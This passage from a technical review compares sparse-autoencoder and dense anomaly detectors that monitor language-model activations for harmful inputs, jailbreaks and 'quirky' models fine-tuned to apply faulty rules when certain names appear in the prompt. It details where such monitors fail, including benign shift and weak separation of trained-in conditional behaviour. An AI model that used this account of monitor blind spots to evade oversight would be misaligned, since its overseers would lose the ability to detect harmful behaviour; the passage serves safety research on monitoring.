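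These papers test the averages or regression coefficients of whole samples, but combining scores also loses little sensitivity on a single input. If a detector runs four scores, each with a false positive rate of 1.25%, the total rate cannot exceed 5%, whether or not the scores are independent. With 16,384 features, a shift in a single feature must then be 4.9 standard deviations for the maximum to catch it half the time, up from 4.6 when the maximum is the only score and uses the full 5%. For a shift spread over all features, the sum of squares needs 0.16 standard deviations per feature instead of 0.13.

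A more open-ended search makes real anomalies harder to detect. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) compares an unlabelled batch with normal data by fitting a small number of local bumps to the difference between their densities. It keeps that number small because a more flexible model also finds larger chance differences in normal data, which a real anomaly then has to exceed.

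## Sparse and dense detectors compared

If sparsity makes anomaly detection feasible, detectors that use it should outperform detectors that ignore it when both are given the same activations. Chen and colleagues tested this on six models, with harmful text as the anomaly. Johnston and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to follow faulty rules for some prompts. In both experiments, sparse and dense detectors each did well in some parts.

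### The safe and unsafe data

Chen and colleagues took their safe activations from nine general data sets and from the safe parts of three safety benchmarks. They held out a fifth of these activations from fitting and used them as the normal test inputs.

The unsafe parts of the same benchmarks supply about 314,000 anomalies per model. BeaverTails contains requests for harmful content, ToxiGen contains toxic and hateful language, and HarmBench contains attacks generated by eight algorithms. Chen and colleagues compute the AUROC and the TPR at 5% FPR for each benchmark, then average each metric across the three.

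The normal sample includes the safe parts of the benchmarks, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognising a benchmark's format. But this also means the detectors were fitted on every kind of harmless input in the test, which a public service could not count on. All three benchmarks share one pool of normal test inputs, so many of the pairs used to compute an AUROC consist of a harmful response and an answer about mathematics or code, which differ in subject as well as in harmfulness.

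### The two sparse detectors

Both sparse detectors start from an SAE and group the safe inputs with K-means.

FreqMask-KM, the simpler detector, is the one in the theorem on estimation. It uses a global mask and the L1 distance to the nearest cluster centre. Apart from the SAE, its main settings are the number of clusters and the mask size k.

LearnedMask-LoRA uses training to choose the features for each cluster:

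1. In each cluster, every feature has a trainable number, and the mask keeps the feature if this number is above zero. Training minimises the error in reconstructing the cluster's activations from the kept features, plus a penalty that discourages keeping many. Switching a feature on or off is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.
2. In clusters that are large enough, a second round of training adjusts the SAE by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It adds a correction of rank 2, 4 or 8 to the encoder and decoder matrices. At rank 8, the corrections have about 330,000 trainable numbers in a model with 4,096 coordinates, compared with 134 million in the SAE itself.
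3. The score is the length of the reconstruction error, using the mask and the adjusted SAE of the nearest cluster.

Chen and colleagues also whiten the error before measuring its length, which generally means rescaling each direction by its spread on normal data. Mahalanobis distance does the same to the whole activation, so LearnedMask-LoRA combines a sparse reconstruction with a dense method of scoring the error.

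### Results on six models

The table gives the AUROC, followed by the TPR at 5% FPR. The last column gives the average across the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Ministral-8B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-oss-20B | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen2-1.5B | Mean of five larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM (sparse) | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.762 / 28.7% | 0.904 / 47.2% |
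| LearnedMask-LoRA (sparse) | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.794 / 35.9% | 0.909 / 61.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 / 45.8% | 0.913 / 40.9% | 0.914 / 45.8% | 0.843 / 42.1% | 0.901 / 64.1% | 0.756 / 26.4% | 0.893 / 47.7% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 / 66.4% | 0.906 / 38.1% | 0.942 / 63.9% | 0.925 / 72.5% | 0.861 / 62.4% | 0.780 / 34.3% | 0.903 / 60.7% |
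| One-class support vector machine | 0.829 / 69.4% | 0.841 / 18.5% | 0.885 / 25.2% | 0.850 / 56.7% | 0.886 / 51.2% | 0.756 / 21.7% | 0.858 / 44.2% |
| CVDD | 0.712 / 35.8% | 0.665 / 34.8% | 0.705 / 41.6% | 0.706 / 42.8% | 0.672 / 35.2% | 0.545 / 13.2% | 0.692 / 38.0% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.389 / 2.2% | 0.475 / 3.6% | 0.389 / 3.8% | 0.535 / 7.8% | 0.665 / 11.6% | 0.507 / 6.3% | 0.491 / 5.8% |

The last two methods train a neural network on the normal activations. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains the network to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores an input by its distance from that point. CVDD (context vector data description) uses several points.

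LearnedMask-LoRA has the highest mean AUROC, but its mean lead over the Gaussian mixture is only about 0.007. The lead ranges from −0.025 on Qwen3-8B to +0.043 on Gemma-4-26B, and without Gemma the mixture would be slightly ahead. LearnedMask-LoRA is within 0.004 of Mahalanobis distance on four of the five larger models, so nearly all of its advantage over Mahalanobis distance comes from GPT-oss-20B.

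The detectors differ more in their catch rates. LearnedMask-LoRA catches 61.5% of unsafe inputs on average, and Mahalanobis distance catches 47.7%. But the mixture, another dense detector, catches 60.7%, and FreqMask-KM catches no more than Mahalanobis distance. Modelling several clusters may explain part of the gain, since both the mixture and LearnedMask-LoRA do this, but it cannot explain all of it, because FreqMask-KM uses clusters too.

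### What the SAE contributes

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the SAE because CVDD's mean AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.806 when they replaced its trained network with the SAE's encoder.

That experiment both adds a sparse representation and removes a network trained for detection, and the removal alone may have helped. Such a network can bring all normal inputs close to a few points by ignoring most differences between inputs, and unsafe inputs may then land near the same points. Deep SVDD's AUROC of about 0.5 suggests that this kind of training fails on these activations.

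A better comparison would apply K-means to the raw activations, without a trained network, and measure the distance to the nearest centre. Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture use neither a trained network nor an SAE, and they have higher AUROCs than CVDD does with one.

### What the mask contributes

Chen and colleagues tested the mask by removing it from FreqMask-KM, so that all 16,384 features counted towards the score, and chose the best number of clusters for this version separately. The mask improved the AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and by 0.090 on Gemma-4-26B. On the other four models, it changed the AUROC by at most 0.014 in either direction.

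On those four models, the mask usually lowers AUROC slightly when both versions have the same number of clusters. Chen and colleagues tried six cluster counts between 10 and 500, which gives 24 comparisons. The masked version had the lower AUROC in 20 and the higher in three. On GPT-oss and Gemma, the mask helped in all 12 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models pack more concepts into each activation and therefore need the mask more. This is possible, but two models are little evidence for a trend, and these two differ from the others in more than size. Their activations have fewer than 2,900 coordinates, compared with 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter models, and their SAEs needed much larger sparsity penalties.

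With 100 clusters on GPT-oss, the AUROC was 0.875 for a mask of 50 features, 0.832 for 100 and 0.748 for 200. It stayed at 0.748 for every larger mask and for no mask. About 150 fairly common features therefore cause the whole drop, and the other 16,000 make no difference, probably because they are almost never active. This does not fit the idea that the mask removes noise from thousands of weak features. L1 distance gives the most weight to features whose strength varies most, so a few strong but uninformative features could produce this pattern. If so, dividing each feature by its standard deviation might work as well as a mask.

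On LLaMA3-8B, the mask hardly matters, perhaps because it keeps 400 features while an average input activates only 66.

### How local the detector needs to be

Separate masks for each cluster did much worse than a global mask, though they should work better if the relevant features vary from one neighbourhood to the next. Chen and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for the per-cluster masks, which may account for some of the difference.

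A local mask also has a weakness that a global mask avoids. It discards the features that would be surprising in its cluster. Suppose features 1 to 50 are common in answers about mathematics and features 51 to 100 are common in stories. If an unsafe input lands in the mathematics cluster but activates feature 60, its score goes up under a global mask of 100 features, which includes that feature. A local mask of 50 features excludes feature 60 because answers about mathematics rarely activate it. LearnedMask-LoRA avoids this problem because anything its mask excludes becomes part of the reconstruction error.

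Using more than 10 clusters helped FreqMask-KM only a little. Going from 10 clusters to the best number raised its AUROC by 0.052 on LLaMA3-8B, by 0.015 to 0.035 on four other models, and not at all on GPT-oss. Chen and colleagues didn't try fewer than 10 clusters, but a test with a single cluster would show how much of the performance depends on clustering.

### Settings chosen with unsafe examples

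Chen and colleagues chose the settings for every method in the same way as the ridge mentioned earlier, by AUROC on each model, which requires unsafe examples. Their ablation results make it possible to estimate how much this helped, by averaging over the five larger models with one setting held the same for all of them:

| Detector and settings | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM, clusters and mask size chosen per model | 0.904 |
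| FreqMask-KM, 50 clusters, mask size chosen per model | 0.890 |
| FreqMask-KM, 100 clusters, the best single mask size (1,600) | 0.832 |
| FreqMask-KM without a mask, 50 clusters | 0.844 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA, adapters switched on or off per model | 0.909 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA, adapters on for every model | 0.889 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA, adapters off for every model | 0.858 |
| Mahalanobis distance, same ridge for every model | 0.893 |

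Mahalanobis distance performs just as well when all models have to share the same settings, because the same ridge was best on every model. Both sparse detectors fall below it under this restriction. LearnedMask-LoRA depends especially on knowing when to turn off its adapters. Turning them off raised the AUROC by 0.046 to 0.096 on four of the larger models but lowered it by 0.101 on GPT-oss.

Requiring the same mask size for every model may be unfair, because the SAEs activate different numbers of features. A developer could set the mask size from the average number of active features, which requires no unsafe examples. But the chosen sizes have no consistent ratio to that average. The mask is about six times the average on LLaMA3-8B, equal to it on GPT-oss and about half of it on Gemma.

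FreqMask-KM is also sensitive to changes that should matter little. On Ministral-8B, its AUROC was 0.767 with 25 clusters, 0.914 with 50 and 0.768 with 100, and Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this. In a test of different layers of LLaMA3-8B on HarmBench alone, the AUROC was 0.956 at layer 25 but 0.799 at layer 24. Activations at neighbouring layers differ by only one update, so the drop probably comes from either settings that suited layer 25 or chance differences between the two SAEs.

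The reported uncertainties do not cover this variation. Chen and colleagues ran FreqMask-KM with five random seeds, which should change only the starting points for K-means, and found a standard deviation of 0.000 on every model. This is surprising because the method's AUROC changes by 0.15 with the number of clusters, and it may mean that K-means started from the same points each time. Training several SAEs with identical settings and comparing the resulting detectors would give a more useful estimate.

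### Whether sparser dictionaries work better

Training SAEs with different sparsity penalties is a more direct test, because it changes the sparsity of the representation but not the activations. Chen and colleagues did this on four models and ran FreqMask-KM on each SAE.

| Model | Average active features (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 66 (0.936), 58 (0.861), 22 (0.858), 9 (0.910) |
| GPT-oss-20B | 393 (0.846), 103 (0.832), 48 (0.900) |
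| Gemma-4-26B | 103 (0.665), 81 (0.627), 55 (0.823), 54 (0.856), 31 (0.835) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 227 (0.762), 213 (0.758), 153 (0.719), 91 (0.643), 53 (0.696) |

Sparser features clearly help only on Gemma, and even there the sparsest SAE is not the best. On LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-1.5B, the least sparse SAE has the highest AUROC. The other settings were chosen for one SAE per model and reused for the rest, which puts the rest at a disadvantage. Still, the results give no general reason to prefer sparser SAEs.

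### Whether the success of dense methods is evidence for sparsity

Chen and colleagues interpret the good results of dense methods as support for their theory. They write that "any successful method must exploit" local sparsity, whether by design or implicitly. They also argue that if normal activations are locally low-dimensional, any reasonable way of finding the relevant subspace should work, and they cite the similar AUROCs of their two sparse detectors as evidence.

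No result of this kind could count against the claim unless implicit use is defined, because a dense method's failure can be taken as evidence that it needs sparsity, and its success as evidence that it uses sparsity implicitly. The version with a separate frequency mask for each cluster also seems a reasonable way to find a local subspace, but it did much worse than Mahalanobis distance.

Mahalanobis distance can benefit implicitly from sparsity only to the extent that sparsity affects the covariance of the activations. The detector uses the normal sample only to estimate a mean and a covariance matrix, so fitting it instead to dense Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance would produce the same detector, apart from sampling error. A low-rank model without sparsity could also produce the same covariance.

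A more specific claim would be that the learned feature directions matter. To test it, one could replace the SAE's encoder with random directions and adjust each threshold so that every feature is active as often as before. For a fair comparison, the random version would need its own clusters and mask, chosen by the same procedure. If FreqMask-KM still worked equally well, the learned directions would not explain its success.

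Randomly rotating the activation space could also help explain why the Gaussian mixture outperforms Mahalanobis distance. Chen and colleagues fitted the mixture with a separate variance for each raw coordinate and no correlations within a component, so rotation changes its scores. If its AUROC fell after a random rotation, the original coordinates would carry information that a mean and full covariance do not capture. If not, its advantage would probably come from having several components.

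### Supervised probes on the two representations

Supervised probes provide a separate comparison of SAE features and raw activations, because they use labels to learn which features matter. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) selects the SAE features that differ most between two labelled classes and trains probes on them. These probes rarely outperformed probes trained on the raw activations.

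The supervised results of Chen and colleagues are also mixed. On five models, a linear probe on SAE features had a higher AUROC than one on raw activations, and on LLaMA3-8B the two were equal. But when they removed the bias term (a constant added to the probe's output) from the probe on SAE features, it did worse than the probe on raw activations on all six models. With a small neural network in place of the linear probe, raw activations were better on LLaMA3-8B (0.979 versus 0.959), SAE features were better on Gemma (0.978 versus 0.969), and the two differed by at most 0.004 on the other models.

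The linear probe mentioned earlier, which outperformed every one-class method, used SAE features. An SAE trained only on safe inputs can therefore preserve the difference between safe and unsafe ones. The weaker results of FreqMask-KM do not mean that the SAE has lost this information, because without labels the detector has no way to learn which differences are important.

### Models trained to answer in two ways

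Johnston and colleagues studied anomalies that are less obvious than harmful text. In their "quirky" models, the name in the prompt determines whether the model answers correctly or applies a faulty rule, which sometimes also gives the right answer. The questions cover subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob. A simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version, according to a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, but it could have succeeded by noticing which name was in the prompt. The new version has 16 names of each kind. Detectors are fitted on a trusted sample of easy questions with four of the "Alice-like" names, then tested on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. Normal test inputs therefore differ from the trusted sample in both difficulty and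 name.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Johnston and colleagues compared two sparse scores with several dense ones. Their SAE came from the original model, before fine-tuning, so its dictionary was not limited to features of the trusted sample. One sparse score counts the active features that never occurred in the trusted sample. The other is a Mahalanobis distance on SAE features that ignores correlations between them. The table shows AUROCs after pooling the scores from different layers:

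| Task | Local outlier factor, activations | Mahalanobis, activations | Mahalanobis, SAE features | Unfamiliar SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| Squaring | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.454 |
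| City population | 0.581 | 0.491 | 0.486 | 0.481 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.558 | 0.532 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.583 | 0.517 | 0.508 | 0.501 |
| Science questions | 0.572 | 0.365 | 0.393 | 0.455 |
| Mean | 0.762 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.737 |

All four scores work on arithmetic and fail on the other tasks. On three of those (sentence implication, hemispheres and science questions), Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. Without these three, the mean AUROCs are between 0.843 and 0.857, and Mahalanobis distance on raw activations is slightly ahead. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.99 with that of the unfamiliar-feature count.

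The tests gave no sign that SAEs make detection easier. EleutherAI had thought it plausible that they would, because SAEs separate features that raw activations mix together. The results also show that detectors do not always need to use the strength of features. The detectors of Chen and colleagues rely on strength, but counting unfamiliar features ignores it and still works almost perfectly on arithmetic.

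The detectors probably respond to the kind of name or to the way the model computes its answer, so high AUROCs on these tasks do not mean that they recognise wrong answers. The count of unfamiliar features had a mean AUROC of 0.747 on questions where the correct and faulty rules give the same answer, and 0.715 where they give different answers.

### Other features and unlabelled test data

Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution features, which describe how a model uses its activations. They estimate how much replacing an attention head's output with its average would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". (An attention head is a part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens.) The estimate is the change in the head's output multiplied by the gradient of that preference, so it doesn't require running the model again for every head.

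On average, attribution features did worse than activations, but they sometimes revealed anomalies that activations did not. On Mistral 7B, the local outlier factor's AUROC for sentence implication was 0.513 with activations and 0.957 with attribution features. On Llama, two SAE-based scores had a correlation of 0.99 with a dense score on the same activations, so they could hardly differ from it that much. Measuring something else about the model may therefore help more than describing the same activations in different coordinates. However, simply joining the two kinds of features did not improve the results.

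A more flexible density model did not help either. A normalizing flow is a network that reversibly transforms data into a simple distribution, so the density of any input can be calculated. Johnston and colleagues trained one on the original Llama model's activations. Using its density directly as a score gave a mean AUROC of 0.581, whereas Mahalanobis distance on its output gave 0.737. Presumably the density measures how unusual an input is for the original model in general, while the Mahalanobis distance compares it with the trusted sample.

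Access to unlabelled test data made a bigger difference than using SAEs. In the "offline" version of the task, the detector could examine all test inputs together, without knowing which were anomalous. It rescaled them by the covariance of the trusted sample, then gave extra weight to directions in which the test inputs had unusually high variance. Its mean AUROC was 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral, compared with 0.741 and 0.816 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Anomalies were common in this test data, and within each task they all came from one faulty rule. Rare or varied anomalies would produce much less excess variance.

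### Why no detector worked on every task

Llama's failure to learn the faulty behaviour explains only some of the poor results. Llama did learn to judge sentiment in two different ways, but no one-class score on activations or SAE features reliably detected this. Detection tended to fail where the average activations for the two kinds of prompt were close together, and changing the coordinates does not create a difference that is missing from the activations.

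Some tasks also had an unintended shift in the correct answers between easy and hard questions. In the science task, "true" was correct for over 99% of the easy questions in the trusted sample, but "false" was correct for over 99% of the hard test questions. The city population task had a similar reversal, but the local outlier factor still had an AUROC of 0.987 on Mistral, compared with 0.581 on Llama.

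On the science questions, the shift may have made correct answers look anomalous. Mahalanobis distance at layer 25 of Mistral had an AUROC of 0.384, so it usually scored prompts that called for correct answers higher than prompts that called for the faulty rule.

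## Unusual is not the same as harmful

A one-class detector scores how unusual an input is, but the person running it wants to know whether the input is harmful. In most of the experiments described so far, the harmless test inputs came from the same data sets as the normal sample, so nearly everything unusual in the test was also harmful. In ordinary use, a harmful input can look normal, as the extreme flattery in Feng and colleagues' benchmark seemed to. The detector can also score a harmless input as unusual because the normal sample contained nothing like it, a problem known as benign shift.

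### A density depends on the coordinates

Some detectors flag inputs that have low density under a model of normal inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that such a detector is not guaranteed to rank anomalies correctly even if the model gives the exact density, because density depends on the coordinates we use to describe the inputs.

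Let normal inputs be numbers x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. Now describe each input by its cube, y = x³. This loses no information, since the cube root recovers x. The density of y is the density of x divided by the slope of the map:

2x / 3x² = 2 / (3x)

This is 6.7 for the input at x = 0.1 and 0.74 for the input at x = 0.9, so 0.9 now looks more anomalous. Both densities are exactly right, and no amount of normal data would give a reason to prefer one over the other.

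With many coordinates, the density at each point is divided by the factor by which the map stretches volume there. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, any ranking of the inputs by density can be produced by some invertible map. Scores based on the typical set have the same weakness because they are also computed from the density.

The argument assumes that no coordinate system is better than another. One reply is that later layers process activations mainly through linear maps, which makes the original coordinates special, at least up to linear changes. An invertible linear map scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so it divides every density by the same number and preserves the ranking of activations by density. But this reply does not cover nonlinear changes of coordinates, such as taking the square root of every feature strength.

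A second reply is to use the ratio of the density of harmful inputs to the density of normal inputs, which is the same in all coordinates because the stretching factor cancels. Flagging low-density inputs is the special case that assumes harmful inputs are spread evenly over the space. Ruff and colleagues found this assumption behind several one-class methods. Inputs spread evenly over x are not spread evenly over x³, so choosing coordinates for these methods amounts to guessing where the harmful inputs are.

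### When detection is learnable at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any method trained only on normal data is guaranteed to succeed. They consider a family of problems, each with its own normal and anomalous distributions. Detection is learnable over the family if, as the normal sample grows, a single method approaches the lowest error its class of detectors can achieve on each problem.

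Overlap between the two distributions rules this out. Let normal inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anomalies between 0.5 and 1.5, and let α be the share of anomalies among the test inputs. The best detector always flags inputs above 1 and never flags those below 0.5. In between, the two densities are equal, so it should flag everything if α is above ½ and nothing if α is below ½. Its error is then

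½ × min(α, 1 − α)

which is 5% both at α = 0.1 and at α = 0.9. But a detector that is right for α = 0.1 has an error of 45% at α = 0.9, and normal training data contain no information about α. Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition: detection is learnable only if the lowest possible error is a linear function of α. Here it is zero at both ends and 25% in the middle.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection can be impossible in a continuous space if the class of detectors has limited flexibility, because anomalies may lie arbitrarily close to the normal data. They also prove that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when there are finitely many possible inputs, anomalies never coincide with normal inputs, and the class of detectors is rich enough. This case is plausible because prompts of limited length are finite in number, but there are vastly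 more of them than any sample could cover.

An operator who fixes the false positive rate in advance does not need to know α to set a threshold. The negative results are also about the worst case over a family of problems, so the natural reply is to consider a smaller family, such as one in which every harmful input changes some familiar feature by a large amount. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is about harmful inputs, so we can only check it against examples of them. Local sparsity describes normal inputs, so it cannot replace this assumption.

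### Two unfamiliar harmless data sets

Chen and colleagues tested benign shift by adding two harmless data sets that the detectors had never seen. One contained 10,042 examples from HellaSwag, which asks for plausible continuations of everyday situations. The other contained 43,835 conversations from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, in which people ask an assistant for help. The researchers kept the threshold that flags 5% of familiar harmless inputs. The table gives the results for FreqMask-KM.

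| Model | AUROC with both kinds of harmless input | Unfamiliar harmless inputs flagged | Unsafe inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 73.0% | 5.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 83.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 12.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 | 62.2% | 0.4% |

On five of the six models, the detector flagged a larger share of the unfamiliar harmless inputs than of the unsafe ones. On three models, the AUROC was worse than chance. When all the harmless inputs were familiar, the same detector had AUROCs between 0.762 and 0.937.

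Benign shift does not explain the whole drop. The share of unsafe inputs caught cannot depend on the new data sets, because the threshold is set using only familiar inputs. Yet on Qwen3-8B that share is 0.0% in this test and 42.9% in the main results. One difference is that this test pools all unsafe inputs, while the main results weight three benchmarks equally. Pooling alone could reduce 42.9% to 0.0% only if a single benchmark supplied more than 99% of the unsafe inputs, so something else about the evaluation probably differed. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of AUROCs. The share of unfamiliar harmless inputs flagged is the cleaner measure, at 2.5 to 18 times the intended 5%.

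For each model, Chen and colleagues also compared how the training data and the new inputs were distributed over the clusters, using the total variation distance, which is at most 1. On all five models for which they give numbers, the unfamiliar harmless inputs were further from the training data than the unsafe inputs were, with distances of 0.76 to 0.90 for the harmless inputs and 0.62 to 0.73 for the unsafe ones.

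### Correcting each cluster with labelled examples

Unsafe inputs and unfamiliar harmless inputs mostly fell into different clusters, which makes a correction possible. On each model, two to nine clusters contained half of all unsafe inputs, and one to three other clusters contained half of the unfamiliar harmless ones.

Suppose unfamiliar harmless inputs score about 30 and fall in cluster A, while unsafe inputs score about 20 and fall in cluster B. Any single threshold that catches the unsafe inputs also flags the harmless ones. Subtracting 25 from every score in cluster A lowers the harmless inputs to about 5, so a threshold can then separate the two groups. The subtraction wouldn't help if it were applied to both clusters, because the harmless inputs would still score higher.

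Chen and colleagues replace the score s(x) with

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

where the two numbers a_c and b_c belong to the cluster c that contains x. They fit these numbers by logistic regression on labelled examples, with the unfamiliar harmless inputs labelled safe. The numbers can reverse the order within a cluster, which helps where unsafe inputs lie closer to the centre than safe ones. Every model had clusters of that kind.

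Many clusters contain few or no labelled examples. The method therefore first fits two numbers, a₀ and b₀, to all the labelled data, then fits a separate pair for each cluster with a penalty for departing from a₀ and b₀. A cluster without labels keeps the shared values, while the pair for a cluster with many labels can differ greatly from them. The method also weights each example to compensate for how rarely its group was sampled, so a labelled unsafe input counts 100 times if the sample contains 1% of all unsafe inputs.

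With about 314,000 unsafe inputs per model, a budget of 1% still provides about 3,140 labelled examples of harm, plus about 540 examples of unfamiliar harmless data. The fit also used half of the familiar harmless inputs, which Chen and colleagues assume to be plentiful. The table shows the range over the six models at this budget, again with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar harmless inputs.

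| Method | AUROC | Unsafe inputs caught | Unfamiliar harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM, uncorrected | 0.265–0.750 | 0–29.5% | 12.3–92.0% |
| FreqMask-KM, corrected | 0.962–0.986 | 68.1–97.8% | 0.2–4.1% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA, corrected | 0.976–0.990 | 83.7–98.1% | 0–0.7% |
| Gaussian mixture, corrected | 0.901–0.985 | 40.2–89.4% | 0.1–6.8% |
| Supervised probe | 0.953–0.981 | 80.0–94.7% | 1.7–7.0% |

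LearnedMask-LoRA had a higher AUROC than the supervised probe on all six models, by 0.006 to 0.023, and FreqMask-KM did on four. These are the paper's best results for sparse detectors. They also suggest that clusters of normal data can help improve detection when labels are limited.

Much smaller budgets also helped. With roughly ten or fewer labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC between 0.730 and 0.892. Doubling the budget from 1% to 2% made almost no difference.

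### What the correction learns

The corrected detector is no longer a one-class method, because it has learned from thousands of harmful examples which clusters are dangerous. In LLaMA3-8B, one cluster contains 60,372 unsafe inputs and 510 familiar safe ones. Flagging only the inputs in that cluster would catch about 19% of all unsafe inputs, more than the 13.7% that the uncorrected score caught, and would flag at most about 1.2% of familiar safe inputs.

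A formula from Chen and colleagues shows how far such rules can go. If safe and unsafe inputs are equally common and V is the total variation distance between their distributions over the clusters, the best rule that looks only at the cluster has an error of

½ (1 − V)

Their published distances imply that V is at least 0.45 on Gemma and 0.62 on Qwen3-8B. A rule of this kind would therefore classify at least 72% of inputs correctly on Gemma and 81% on Qwen3-8B without using the anomaly score. To measure what the score adds, one could set a_c to zero in every cluster and fit only b_c.

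The comparison with the supervised probe also favours the correction because it has fewer parameters to fit. The correction has 100 to 400, two for each cluster, while a linear probe on SAE features has more than 16,000. With 3,140 unsafe examples, a simple probe on a few hundred well-chosen features might do as well as the corrected detectors.

A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues tested the correction on the same two harmless data sets they used to fit it. The low false-alarm rates therefore show that the detector can learn to accept HellaSwag and HH-RLHF from labelled examples of both. It might still flag a third kind of harmless input, such as legal documents or text in a language missing from the training data. Fitting the correction on HellaSwag and testing it on HH-RLHF would be a simple check.

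Chen and colleagues point out that supervised detectors are also sensitive to benign shift. A probe trained to distinguish attacks from school mathematics may flag anything unlike mathematics as an attack, so detectors trained with labels for harm still need varied harmless data.

### Jailbreak detectors on unfamiliar harmless prompts

Research on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, gives conflicting evidence on how badly benign shift affects detectors. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines JailDAM, a detector that trains an autoencoder on harmless inputs only. The original test used harmless inputs of a familiar kind, and the new test added harmless data from other domains, such as questions about medical images. JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706, and its precision, the share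 of flags that are correct, fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. It still caught 94.5% of the attacks, down from 97.6%, but false alarms rose from about 5 to about 72 per 100 attacks in the test.

Precision depends on how many harmless inputs a test contains, so part of that fall may only reflect a larger harmless set. The AUROC also fell, though, and it does not depend on that number. JailDAM scores embeddings from CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, rather than the activations of the model it protects, so the result does not transfer directly to activation-based detectors.

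In the same paper, a Mahalanobis distance on the activations of the vision-language model LLaVA, fitted to only 414 harmless prompts, had an AUROC of 0.994. This test was easy enough to mislead, because all the harmless test prompts came from the same data set as those 414. The detector could succeed just by recognising that data set.

The paper's remedy is to use harmful examples as well. Its contrastive score is the distance to the nearest harmless group minus the distance to the nearest harmful group, which approximates the logarithm of the density ratio in the reply to Le Lan and Dinh. With a second autoencoder for harmful inputs, JailDAM's AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915 on a harder benchmark with unfamiliar attacks. But the performance of contrastive detectors depends on which attacks their examples include. Two versions that used LLaVA's activations failed on attacks spread over several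 turns of a conversation until they were given five to ten examples of them.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report much less trouble with unfamiliar harmless inputs in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. They trained their detector on harmless questions from one data set and tested it on harmless questions from another. Its AUROC, averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, was between 0.971 and 0.984 on three models. They also report that the detector gave low scores to harmless prompts chosen to be complex and unfamiliar.

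Their detector uses a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe. An autoencoder fitted only to harmless inputs then learns which sequences of probabilities across the layers are normal, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The probes are trained on 100 pairs of harmless and openly harmful requests, so the method uses labels for harm but needs no examples of jailbreaks.

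This probably explains much of the difference from JailDAM. A question about an X-ray is unusual in a general-purpose embedding, but it may not score as unsafe on any of the probes. The probes discard most information about subject matter before the detector measures how unusual an input is. When Liang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with raw activations from all layers, performance fell more than in any of their other ablations. The directions the detector used thus came from labelled examples of harm, and normal data only set the expected values along them.

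An AUROC can be computed without a threshold, but the detector needs one to make decisions. Liang and colleagues set it using about 100 harmless prompts from the same data set as the harmless test prompts. This remains a weakness because an operator would need a fresh harmless sample whenever the traffic changed.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Harmless inputs can also cause false alarms by resembling harmful ones. A question about how a poison affects the body may share most of its features with a request for help using one. A sample of normal inputs drawn from mathematics and everyday instructions would contain few such questions.

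Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) included prompts of this kind in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, a study of how a model's uncertainty changes over a prompt. At each token, they applied the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities is high when the model is uncertain. They then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure whether entropy tends to rise or fall from the first token to the last.

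The trend separated harmful from ordinary prompts better than the average entropy did, and it worked best in intermediate layers. But harmless prompts written in the style of harmful requests reduced the separation. Nikolenko and colleagues describe their result as a diagnostic characterisation, not a finished detector.

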